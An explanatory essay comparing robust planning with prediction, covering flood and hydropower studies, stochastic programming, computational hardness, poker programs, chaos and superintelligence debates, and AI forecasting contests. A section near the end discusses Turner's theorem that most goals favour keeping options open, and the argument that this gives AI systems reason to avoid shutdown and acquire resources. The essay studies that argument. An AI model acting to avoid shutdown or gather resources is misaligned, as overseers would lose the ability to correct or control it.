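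The RDM analysis began with 5,000 simulated futures in which the authorities did nothing. Flood damage exceeded 50 billion euros in 972 of them. Of these, 91 per cent combined severe climate change with a growing urban population, and 90 per cent of all the futures with that combination exceeded the 50 billion. The researchers tested five options against these conditions, kept the best two and looked for their remaining weaknesses. Another round produced an adaptive plan. The authorities first build dikes for a flood expected once in 500 years, with half a metre to spare, and raise them to a once-in-1,000-years standard if the river's flow suggests severe climate change. This plan had lower costs, less damage and fewer deaths than the earlier versions.

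A genetic algorithm tested 1,000 pathways, or sequences of actions, in 200 futures each. It scored them on the average and standard deviation of deaths, damage and construction costs. Eleven pathways remained. The cheaper ones generally protected people less well, but some were nearly as effective as the most expensive and cost much less on average. Their main drawback was that their costs varied more from one future to another.

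When Kwakkel and colleagues scored the RDM plan in the same way, it belonged in the same set as the eleven pathways, because none of them beat it on all six scores. This is a weak test, because a plan can pass by doing well on just one score. Doing nothing would also pass, because no plan that costs money can beat it on cost.

The comparison reports none of the three measures of what a plan gives up. To calculate regret, the researchers would have had to find the best plan for each future, which would have required deciding how much money a life is worth. They reasonably left that trade-off to the people who would use the results, but this means the study doesn't show how close either method came to perfect foresight.

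An earlier study of shipping on the Waas, by Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues, lets us estimate the price of robustness directly, because its main options differ mostly in cost. If small-scale dredging proved enough to keep the river navigable, a planner who had chosen large-scale dredging would have wasted roughly 0.2 million euros.

### Dams and power stations in Africa

A 2015 World Bank study by Raffaello Cervigni and colleagues compared plans for water and power infrastructure across much of sub-Saharan Africa. To measure regret, it compared plans that ignored climate change with robust plans and with plans made with perfect foresight. The study estimated that in dry futures, planners who ignored climate change could lose 5 to 60 per cent of hydropower revenue, depending on the river basin. In wet futures, they would miss the chance to generate more power from the extra water.

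The 5 to 60 per cent includes losses that no planner could have avoided, so it does not measure the gain from planning better. Suppose a set of dams would earn 100 if the climate stayed the same. In a dry future it earns 60 under the old plan, 67 under a robust plan and 70 under a plan made with perfect foresight. The old plan's revenue is down by 40 per cent, but 30 of those 40 points come from the drought itself. Regret, the shortfall from the perfect-foresight plan, is 10 for the old plan and 3 for the robust plan.

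*Climate resilience of Eastern African energy infrastructure* describes a later study, published in *Nature Communications*, of a group of countries that trade electricity. The researchers linked a model of power supply to a model of the Nile's water and ran them under several climates. They then calculated the regret of choosing each expansion plan over the others, and the range of costs for each country with limited and with perfect foresight. The most resilient plan was the one optimised for a climate slightly wetter than the historical trend.

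The plan in that result was both robust and forecast-optimal, because it was optimal for one of the futures and did acceptably in the rest. A planner who forecast a slightly wetter climate might have adopted it without any robust method, but only the comparison across climates could show that it was a safe choice if the forecast was wrong.

### The results together

| Study | Plans compared | Futures | Measure of cost | Result |
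|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempert and Collins | Optimal, precautionary and three kinds of robust strategy | A range of lake thresholds | Regret | The three robust approaches chose similar strategies |
| McInerney and colleagues | Strategies chosen by different criteria | Uncertain climate thresholds | Loss of expected performance | Robustness means a small expected loss for much better worst cases |
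| Hall and colleagues | Emissions paths chosen by RDM and info-gap theory | Uncertain climate thresholds | A comparison of recommendations | Similar but not identical recommendations |
| Cervigni and colleagues | Plans that ignore climate change, robust plans, perfect foresight | Dry to wet climates | Regret | Ignoring a drier climate goes with 5 to 60% less hydropower revenue, part of it unavoidable |
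| *Climate resilience of Eastern African energy infrastructure* | Power expansion plans, with limited and perfect foresight | Several climates | Regret | A plan for a slightly wetter climate was the most resilient |
| Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues | Small-scale and large-scale dredging | 30 | Price of robustness | About 0.2 million euros, or ten times the cost of the smaller plan |
| Kwakkel and colleagues | 14 RDM policies and 1,000 pathways | 5,000 for each policy, 200 for each pathway | None of the three | No pathway beat the RDM plan on every score |

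These results are more useful for showing which conditions make robust plans give up a lot than for calculating an average. An average would be meaningless because the results measure different things (utility in an imaginary village, revenue from real dams and the cost of dredging an imaginary river) and use different plans for comparison.

### What makes the loss small or large

Suppose the village's lake has a threshold of 8 tonnes. If the village knew this, it would allow 8 tonnes from the start and gain 360 million over 20 years, ignoring interest. A cautious village starts at 4 tonnes and samples the water until it knows the threshold.

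| Plan | Total gain (millions) | Loss against perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 4 tonnes | 280 | 22% |
| Move to 8 tonnes after 5 years | 340 | 6% |
| Move to 8 tonnes after 15 years | 300 | 17% |
| Move after 5 years, at a cost of 50 | 290 | 19% |

Adaptation removes most of the loss when the signal is early and the change is free. It loses two-thirds of that benefit if the signal comes ten years later, and five-sixths if the change costs 50 million. If the village could find the threshold only by polluting more, it might not get a clear signal until the lake was lost.

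The two methods on the Waas used different signals to decide when to act. The pathways moved to the next action if a flood of a stated severity had occurred in the previous five years, so people had to suffer the damage first. The RDM plan monitored the number of days of very low river flow, averaged over 30 years. This could give a warning before any flood, but a 30-year average lags a steady trend by about 15 years.

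Robustness also requires little sacrifice when many plans are nearly as good as the best one. If a plan's benefit falls with the square of its distance from the ideal size, a plan half as far from the ideal loses only a quarter as much. A planner can then move some way towards safety and lose very little benefit. Some Waas pathways were nearly as effective as the most expensive, which suggests that this is partly true of flood protection there. Small departures from the best plan matter more for the lake, because that plan is right at the edge of a disaster. One tonne too many ruins the lake, and each tonne of safety margin costs a full million a year.

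Dams last for decades, and most are hard to enlarge once built. A dry future calls for less hydropower and a wet one for more, so planning for one makes a dam perform worse in the other. A robust plan will probably have noticeable regret in at least one of these futures.

### Evidence from real outcomes

Every result in the table comes from a model. Kwakkel and colleagues point out that researchers can evaluate a plan as written, the process of drafting it, or its performance once it has been carried out. Their study covers the first two.

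Simulations probably make adaptive plans in particular look better than they are, because simulated authorities act as soon as they see the trigger. If the village took another five years to act on its samples, its loss would double from 20 to 40 million. Kwakkel and colleagues also estimated the cost of each option separately, which they acknowledge ignores interactions and economies of scale. The analyst's choices affect the results too. After the first round of the RDM analysis, Kwakkel and colleagues lowered the damage that counted as a failure from 50 billion euros to 10 billion, so their counts of failures from different rounds are not comparable. They had started with the higher threshold mainly because the lower one gave the algorithm too many failures to describe clearly.

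The Thames plan provides a little evidence from practice. Monitoring led the Environment Agency to bring forward a decision on the barrier, but nobody can yet tell whether London will pay less or flood less than it would have under a fixed plan.

Better evidence will be hard to get even from plans that run to completion. A village that stays at 4 tonnes and keeps its lake never finds out whether the threshold was 5 or 50, so it can't calculate how much it gave up by being cautious. If another village allows 8 tonnes and is lucky, its decision will look better than it was. Comparing many places would reduce the effect of luck. If half of 60 water companies adopted adaptive plans and half didn't, researchers could compare their costs and shortages after 20 years. But companies in one region share the same droughts, so 60 companies might provide only a few independent tests.

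Researchers could get an answer sooner by taking the data planners had in, say, 1990, drawing up a robust plan and a forecast-optimal one, and calculating how each would have done since. They would have to keep their knowledge of what happened from influencing the plans, which the army analysts who replayed the Falklands War could not do. One safeguard would be to fix in advance the rules for making both plans and apply them to dozens of towns, including those where the old forecast turned out right.

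## Whether more computation closes the gap to perfect foresight

Suppose researchers ran that test on data from 1990 and found that a town's robust plan had earned less than the best plan in hindsight. Part of the shortfall might be a *search loss*, because the planners missed a plan that scored better in their own model. Part might be a *model loss*, because their model, odds or set of futures was wrong. The rest is an *information loss*, because the town had to act before it knew what would happen. More computation can remove the search loss. It reduces the model loss only where planners have data or a theory to work from, and it does not reduce the information loss.

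### A farmer who plants before the weather

Stochastic programming is a family of methods for finding the plan with the best average result under stated probabilities. John Birge and François Louveaux's textbook on the subject gives the example of a farmer with 500 acres for wheat, maize and sugar beet. His cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of maize, and buying either crop costs 40 per cent more than he would get by selling it. Sugar beet sells for $36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons and for $10 a ton beyond it. All three yields will be 20 per cent above average, average or 20 per cent below, with equal probability, and he has to plant before he knows which. The table gives his profit in dollars.

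| Acres of wheat, maize and beet | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 80, 300 (best for average yields) | 148,000 | 118,600 | 55,120 | 107,240 |
| 170, 80, 250 (best hedged plan) | 167,000 | 109,350 | 48,820 | 108,390 |
| Best for each year, known in advance | 167,667 | 118,600 | 59,950 | 115,406 |

The plan for average yields fills the beet quota in an average year but exceeds it by 1,200 tons in a good year. The hedged plan moves 50 acres from beet to wheat and never exceeds the quota. It earns $19,000 more than the first plan in good years, which outweighs earning $9,250 less in average years and $6,300 less in bad ones.

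With unlimited computation, the farmer can find the hedged plan and gain $1,150 a year, which is 14 per cent of the gap to perfect foresight. If his probabilities are right, further calculation will not help him. The remaining $7,016 is the value of perfect information, which he can get only by learning what the weather will be before he plants.

The hedged plan earns the least of the three in a bad year, so it isn't a cautious plan. A farmer who wanted the best possible worst year would plant 100 acres of wheat, 25 of maize and 375 of beet. He would never earn less than $59,950, but he would average only $86,600, which is $21,790 less than under the hedged plan. That loss comes from his choice of goal, so more computation wouldn't recover it.

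### Why knowing first is never worse on average

Let v(x, s) be the payoff of plan x in future s, let p(s) be the probability of that future, and let x* be the plan with the highest average payoff. Someone who knows the future can always choose x* anyway, so in every future

maxₓ v(x, s) ≥ v(x*, s).

Multiplying both sides by p(s) and adding up the futures gives

Σ p(s) maxₓ v(x, s) ≥ Σ p(s) v(x*, s).

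The left side is the average with perfect information, and the right side is the best average anyone can achieve without it. The inequality holds whatever the probabilities are, so people who disagree about them can all accept it. It also covers adaptive plans, because x can be a complete set of rules for responding to events. But it assumes that knowing the future doesn't change how other people behave.

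When one plan is best in every future, the best hedged plan costs the same as planning with perfect information. Birge and Louveaux give a small example in which planning for the average value can cost 6.75, while the best hedged plan and planning with perfect information both cost 4, so computation closes the whole gap. They then keep the same cost formula but change the possible outcomes. Planning for the average now finds the best hedged plan, at a cost of 6.5, so more computation gains nothing, although perfect information would lower the cost to 3.5.

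A planner can't tell which case applies from the amount of uncertainty alone. In another of their examples, making one quantity more variable triples the value of perfect information and reduces the gain from hedging to zero.

### When the farmer has the odds wrong

Suppose bad years come half the time, average years a third of the time and good years a sixth, but the farmer still believes all three are equally likely.

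| Plan | Mean profit at the true odds |
|---|---|
| Best for average yields | 91,760 |
| Hedged for equal odds | 88,693 |
| Hedged for the true odds (100, 100, 300 acres) | 92,067 |
| Perfect information | 97,453 |

A farmer with the hedged plan has no search loss by his own model, but he has a model loss of $3,373 and earns $3,067 less than a neighbour who planned for average yields. A more thorough search made him worse off because it fitted his plan more closely to incorrect odds.

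Harvest records could show the farmer that his odds are wrong. Over 30 years he should expect 10 bad years if the chance of one is a third, as he assumes, and 15 if it is a half. If he is right, the chance of seeing 15 or more is about 4 per cent. A computer can do this calculation instantly, but it can't lengthen the record or establish how the crops' yields vary together. If the three yields vary independently and can take any value in the range, Birge and Louveaux's best plan becomes roughly 136 acres of wheat, 85 of maize and 279 of beet. Choosing the right description of the yields requires evidence about whether the crops fail in the same years.

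Sometimes, though, a better calculation can produce a forecast. At equal odds, suppose the farmer could learn only whether the year will be bad. He would plant 375 acres of beet before a bad year and otherwise keep the hedged plan, and his average would rise by $3,710, more than half the value of perfect information. If a more detailed climate model could extract that forecast from this winter's ocean temperatures, then what looked like an information loss was a model loss, which more computation could recover. If nothing measurable in winter predicts the summer, no amount of computation can get him the $3,710.

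### Why the best plan can be hard to find

The farmer makes one decision and faces three possible futures. For larger problems of this kind, computers don't have to try every plan. In another of the textbook's examples, a planner picks a number x between 0 and 10. The right number then turns out to be 1, 2 or 4, with equal probability, and her penalty is the distance between it and x.

The computer first tries x = 0, where the average cost is 7/3 and falls by 1 for each unit that x rises. Because the cost curve bends upward, it cannot lie below the line 7/3 − x. A trial at x = 10 gives a second line, x − 7/3. The two lines cross at x = 7/3, so the computer tries that next, and then 1.5. The four lines together show that the average cost cannot be lower than 1, a bound they reach at x = 2. On its fifth trial, the computer finds that the true cost at x = 2 is also 1, so no other choice can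 have a lower average cost.

Longer sequences of decisions are much harder to plan. With ten stages and ten possible outcomes at each, there are ten billion end points. A computer that checks a million a second would need almost three hours to test one plan against all of them, and with twenty stages it would need about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more stages in the same time.

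Sampling avoids most of that work when the plan is already fixed. The computer can estimate a plan's average result from 10,000 random sequences, with a standard error of 1 per cent of the standard deviation. But to choose the best action at each stage, it has to estimate how well every later stage could go from there. If it samples 100 outcomes at every stage, ten stages again give 10²⁰ end points. *On complexity of stochastic programming problems* argues that sampling can solve two-stage linear problems with reasonable accuracy, but that multi-stage problems are in general intractable. Theorists have shown that, for a broad class of linear problems, sampling gets close to the best plan in reasonable time if the number of stages is fixed.

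Exact solutions can be too hard to compute even for problems with only two stages. *A Unified Framework for Multistage and Multilevel Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) reports that two-stage problems with a continuous range of outcomes are in general *#P-hard*, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. It also cites a 2016 proof that even an approximate solution can be this hard to find, so the difficulty may depend on how much accuracy the planner demands. Buchheim (2026), in *On the complexity of two-stage stochastic linear optimization with small second stage*, proved that the problem remains this hard when the only uncertain quantity is a single number spread evenly over an interval. The difficulty disappears if the number of second-stage constraints is also fixed.

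A robust planner with several stages must check whether there is a first action such that, for every outcome, there is a second action that works for every further outcome, and so on. Each extra stage adds another "for every" and another "there is". *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) shows that, for many standard problems, each stage raises the difficulty by two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks classes of problems by difficulty. If the number of stages can grow with the problem, these problems become *PSPACE-complete*, as hard as anything a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time.

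Multi-stage problems with probabilities seem to be similar. *Confidence-based Reasoning in Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2011) describes them as PSPACE-hard when the planner's actions affect the probabilities. Researchers expected the same to be true in the ordinary case, where actions don't affect the probabilities, but this was still unproven at the time.

Limiting how often a plan may change doesn't make the best one easy to find either. *Balancing adaptability and predictability* (2026) proves that the problem is already NP-hard with three stages and one permitted revision. (No known method solves every large NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.)

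These results describe the hardest problems of each kind, and many real problems have a structure that makes them easier to solve. Suppose a reservoir can be at any of 100 levels, the operator can choose from ten releases, and each season's rain takes one of ten values that don't depend on earlier seasons. The operator then needs to know only the present level, and working backwards from the last of ten seasons takes 100,000 calculations instead of billions. This shortcut fails if the best release also depends on the past ten years of rain.

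### When adapting adds little

A planner who can't find the best adaptive plan can sometimes use a fixed one with a moderate loss in performance. *On the Power of Robust Solutions in Two-Stage Stochastic and Adaptive Optimization* (Bertsimas and Goyal) compares fixed robust plans with plans that can respond fully once the uncertainty resolves. It finds that the fixed plan approximates the adaptive one well under fairly general assumptions about the uncertainty.

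To see why, suppose a town must meet a demand for water that could be anything from 0 to 100, with probabilities symmetric around 50, and that costs are linear. A fixed plan has to cover 100. The town can do that by doubling everything in the cheapest plan for 50, so the best fixed plan costs at most twice as much as that plan. An adaptive plan supplies 50 on average, and because costs are linear, its average cost can't be lower than the cost of the cheapest plan for 50. The best fixed plan therefore costs at most twice as much as the best adaptive plan does on average.

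Twice the cost is still a lot of money, and the argument depends on symmetry. If a town needs no water in 99 years out of 100 and 100 units in the other, and water costs 1 per unit whether the town buys it before or after seeing the demand, a fixed plan costs 100 a year. An adaptive plan costs 1 a year on average. Adapting is most valuable against rare, large events, so planners who worry about disasters have the most to gain from the harder search for an adaptive plan.

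Adapting also recovers part of the information loss, as waiting a year did for the company with the plant. *Adjustability in Robust Linear Optimization* links the value of information to the difference between deciding before the uncertainty resolves and deciding afterward.

### Poker without predicting the opponent

Poker programs have almost no model loss, because the rules and the odds of every card are known exactly. In 2017 Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won about 15 big blinds (the larger of two compulsory bets) per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. In 2019 their program Pluribus beat professionals at the six-player game by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without a forecast of how its opponents would play, each program computed a general strategy, called a *blueprint*, by playing against copies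 of itself, and then calculated further during the hands.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such programs try to lower their *exploitability*. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) defines this as how much more an ideal opponent could win against a strategy than against perfect play. Exploitability is zero at a *Nash equilibrium*, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

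They illustrate it with a coin game in which both players secretly choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing if the choices differ.

| First player's strategy | Opponent chooses heads | Opponent chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 |
| Always tails | 0 | 2 |

The first player can choose heads two-thirds of the time and average 0.67 points per round whatever the opponent does, so she needs no prediction. Against a weak opponent who always chooses heads, she would earn a third of a point more per round by always choosing heads too. But that is better only if the opponent chooses heads more than two-thirds of the time. If she is wrong about that, she can lose more than she hoped to gain, and a clever opponent might choose heads for a while to mislead her.

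In poker, an equilibrium strategy wins money from weak players because many of their mistakes lose money against any opponent, but it wins less than a strategy tailored to those mistakes could. If an opponent folds to every large bet, a professional who notices will bluff constantly, while an equilibrium player will keep bluffing at the usual rate. Between sessions, Libratus used the professionals' bets to find and repair weaknesses in its own strategy rather than to exploit weaknesses in theirs.

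The guarantee also holds only for the two-player game. With six players, the others can make an equilibrium player lose even without intending to, so the evidence for Pluribus comes from its results. Both programs still lost many hands because of cards they couldn't see. A player who saw every card would have won far more, and no amount of calculation could have revealed the hidden cards to the programs.

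### Calculating during the game

Extra calculation during play helps most when the original strategy, called the blueprint, is poor. Kubicek and colleagues tested this on small versions of three games, with blueprints from early, middle and late in training. Every method of extra calculation made the weakest blueprints less exploitable. In two of the games, their main method seemed to make the strongest blueprints slightly more exploitable, probably because of sampling errors and too little time to finish the calculation.

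In tests on larger games, both sides got equal extra computing time. One side used it to study the current position, and the other used it to keep improving its strategy for the whole game. The side that studied the position won over 80 per cent of Battleship games. A planner with limited computing time may likewise do better to save some of it until she knows which situation she is in.

Recalculating a strategy can also make it easier to beat if the calculation relies on a guess about what the opponent did earlier. In the coin game, a first player who estimates the chance of heads at 68 per cent will calculate that she should always choose heads. An opponent who foresees this will choose tails. One remedy is to let an imaginary opponent reconsider earlier choices during the calculation, so that the new strategy must work against those choices too. This guarantees a strategy no more exploitable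 than the blueprint, but only if the calculation runs until it converges.

Other recent programs divide their computation between training and play in different ways. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) spent seven days on four graphics processors training an agent to play Generals.io, a real-time strategy game. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Obscuro, introduced in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), plays a form of chess in which players can't see the whole board. It relies entirely on search during the game and runs on consumer hardware, though it uses a conventional chess program's method of judging positions. Ataraxos, the subject of *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), combines training and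 search to play Stratego, a board game in which both sides hide the identity of their pieces. Kubicek and colleagues call it superhuman.

These programs found very strong strategies in problems far too large to solve exactly, so the hardness results don't rule out large gains in practice. But all of them trained or searched with the exact rules of the game they would play. A reservoir planner can run just as many simulations, but part of her rainfall model is a guess.

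## Whether a superintelligence would gain more from robust planning than from prediction

A superintelligence would presumably forecast next year's rainfall better than a human planner, but if rainfall is close to unpredictable, its advantage would be small. Some researchers think much of what matters to people is similarly unpredictable. Their critics reply that a capable planner can steer events without forecasting them far ahead.

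### Where prediction runs out

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how far some skills can improve. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

AI Impacts, the research group that published their article, works through a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces between round posts. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart strike a post's curved surface at slightly different angles, so they leave in different directions. By the next post, the distance between them has grown by a factor of at least

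2L/R,

where L is the gap between posts and R is their radius. With a gap of 5 centimetres and a radius of 2, the factor is 5. If the starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 2.4 centimetres, and nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next post.

Forecasts of the ball's path lengthen only slowly as measurement improves. Someone who can measure its position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3 bounces, and someone who can measure it a million times more precisely can predict about 12.

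The limit on prediction applies to the path of a particular ball. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. They also suggest that chaos in the brain would make it hard to control a person precisely for long. This may protect people less than it seems to, because a fraudster who writes to 10,000 people doesn't need to know which of them will reply.

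### The AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that intelligence brings diminishing returns in long-range strategy. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The human asks for advice that she can check against a measure such as market share. The AI executive can follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. Barak and Edelman expect AI to far outdo people at engineering but to have little advantage over the human as an executive, because elaborate strategies fail when events are unpredictable.

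They add that long-range strategy is hard to learn. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't. If each decision had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6 per cent of sequences of 100 decisions would avoid one. A program that learned only from final results would then have almost no successes to learn from.

The evidence about people comes from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, on a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

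| Occupation | Average score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Leaders of large companies score less than one standard deviation above average on cognitive tests, and lower than doctors, who earn a third as much. Some argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, these companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

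The same table contains some evidence against them. Chief executives of larger companies score higher, and larger companies presumably need more long-range planning. The averages are also what we would expect if leadership required many talents. Suppose success depended equally on nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, and companies hired from the top 1 per cent of people by total score. The average leader would then be only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though every leader would benefit from more of it.

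AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts that intelligence helps less over long horizons, but argues that the rules of thumb that work over those horizons are hard to find. A superintelligence's lead in strategy could therefore be smaller than people expect but still large enough to matter.

The human executive's position also depends on being able to judge advice. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. But they define a long-term strategy as one that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. If so, the human executive can't check her adviser's ten-year plan the way a student checks a proof. She can reject any plan she doesn't understand, but she loses nothing by doing so only if Barak and Edelman are right that such plans seldom work.

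### Steering instead of forecasting

The writer Gwern Branwen objected to the pinball argument because good players keep the ball in play for a very long time by catching it on a flipper and aiming for ramps that bring it back. AI Impacts concedes that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table, but treats this as a sign that prediction is limited. Branwen takes the same fact to show that the limit on prediction doesn't cap the score.

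He argues that speed, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. For example, suppose a player at the simplified table can nudge the ball back on course between bounces, but loses the ball if it strays more than 2 centimetres off course.

| Bounces between nudges | Precision the player needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 mm |
| 3 | 0.16 mm |
| 6 | 0.0013 mm |
| 12 | about the width of an atom |

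A player who corrects the ball's path after every bounce can keep it in play indefinitely with measurements only as precise as a ruler's. If she measures to a tenth of a millimetre, each nudge has to move the ball only about half a millimetre. Branwen gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. He also cites Millner and Heyen, in whose model a planner needs less foresight when she can adjust cheaply.

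Frequent corrections only work if the planner can influence the system, however, and planners often can't. People can seed clouds, for example, but they can't control a drought from day to day. When an action takes 30 years to have its full effect, as cutting emissions may, a planner who makes frequent corrections still has to look 30 years ahead. If an opponent is also influencing the system, the planner has to predict what the opponent will do, overpower him or find a strategy that works whatever he does.

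The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection, that Barak and Edelman's argument suits systems that vary within fixed bounds, such as the weather, where all information about the starting point eventually disappears. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, so an early advantage can persist or increase.

Suppose two firms start at the same size. One tends to grow by 5 per cent a year and the other by 10, and random shocks of about 10 per cent hit each firm every year. These are the chances that the faster-growing firm is larger.

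| Years later | Chance that the faster firm is larger | Likely error in forecasting either firm's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | up to about 20% |
| 10 | 85% | up to a factor of 1.9 |
| 30 | 96% | up to a factor of 2.9 |

The winner becomes easier to forecast, even though the size of each firm becomes harder to forecast. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about the chess program Stockfish. A weaker player can safely predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

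Barak replied to Kosoy that the predictable part of a long-run trend is usually simple, so a simple rule captures it about as well as a sophisticated one. That is true of forecasting the two firms, but it doesn't explain how a firm becomes the one that grows by 10 per cent. Kosoy's argument, however, depends on the faster firm keeping its advantage for decades. If the slower firm can copy its methods after two years, or buy the same AI, most of the lead disappears. Starting positions also matter. For example, a club player could beat Stockfish if Stockfish started with only its king and a few pawns.

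### What a more capable planner would gain

Robust methods also rely on forecasts, for example to choose between two affordable ventures or to simulate a robot's surroundings. Better models would therefore improve a superintelligence's robust plans as well as its forecasts, so it is more useful to compare the gains from predicting further ahead with the gains from responding better to what it can already see.

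Millner and Heyen's model allows such a comparison. The table uses their formula for a target that jumps once and stays there, with a discount factor of 0.95. A planner with no forecasts and an adjustment cost of 3 has a loss of 100.

| Perfect forecasts | Adjustment cost 3 | Adjustment cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 56 |
| 1 period | 58 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 38 | 9 |

Unlimited foresight alone removes 62 per cent of the original loss, and cutting the adjustment cost by nine-tenths alone removes 44 per cent. Combining the lower adjustment cost with a one-period forecast removes 89 per cent, and extending that forecast to unlimited foresight adds only 2 points. A superintelligence that could retool factories cheaply would therefore gain little from long forecasts in a case like this. It is unclear how far intelligence would lower the cost, since retooling also takes steel, electricity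 and time.

Testing more futures would help as well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust human forecasters but which an AI system can work through for a modest fee. People could get most of this gain by paying the same fee. A superintelligence might also think of futures that people leave out, as the Channel Tunnel's forecasters left out budget airlines. Once it told people about such a future, they could test their own plans against it.

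Speed is harder to share. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and that top human forecasters already use AI. But a firm whose board meets monthly and must approve every change can still take up to a month to respond. That delay hardly matters for a reservoir, but it could decide the outcome of a cyberattack or a price war. The board could remove it by letting the AI act without approval, but that would make the human-run firm more like its rival.

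Running trials in parallel saves time only when they don't depend on one another. A laboratory with enough equipment could test 1,000 catalysts in a week instead of one a week for 19 years. But a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many run at once. If each trial has to build on the last, ten take 50 years. The superintelligence could reduce the number of rounds by designing better experiments, or replace some rounds with simulations if its theory were good enough.

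Copies also help with irreversible mistakes. The learner with one machine had no safe way to find out whether the red button would break it permanently. With 100 identical machines, it could press red on one and risk only 1 per cent of its income. But there is only one climate, so a superintelligence would face the same choice as people between forgoing a possible gain and risking a permanent loss. It might do better than people by working out from other evidence what an action would do, which would be an advantage in prediction.

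### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A reward function assigns a value to each state of the world. Suppose an agent can go through a left door, which leads only to room A, or a right door, which leads to a choice between rooms B and C, and that it must stay forever in the room it picks. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms. The most valuable room is behind the right door in four of them, so going right is optimal for two-thirds of these reward functions.

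If the left door means an AI system is switched off and the right door leads to 100 different rooms, 100 of the 101 possible outcomes are behind the right door. This is why many researchers expect a wide range of goals to give an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources.

The agent in this example isn't uncertain about anything. It knows what every room is worth and goes straight to the best one. Only the observer doesn't know the reward function. An agent with perfect foresight would still choose the right door just as often, so the theorem doesn't show that a superintelligence would value flexibility as a hedge against surprises, the way the company did when it waited a year before building its plant.

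The result also depends on both doors being free, and options in the real world often cost money. If the rooms have random values between 0 and 1 and going right subtracts 0.3 from the reward, only 38 per cent of reward functions favour going right.

Applying the theorem to trained systems requires further assumptions. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a system trained to fill in tax forms may have no goals that extend beyond completing the form. Turner himself argued in 2022 that training with rewards doesn't generally produce an agent that pursues reward. The same year, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the mathematics to many non-optimal decision-makers, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. That answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but someone still has to show that training selects goals in the way the theorem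 requires.

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if pursuing that goal improves performance in training. Kosoy replies that selection for one thing can produce agents that want another, as evolution selected for reproduction and produced people with many other aims. Both could be right, because a goal may appear in some systems but not all. The theorem is better evidence about what a capable agent with long-term goals would do than about whether training will produce such an agent.

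### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasters improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
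| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the data are consistent with either side leading by about 6 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass its professionals by mid-2027.

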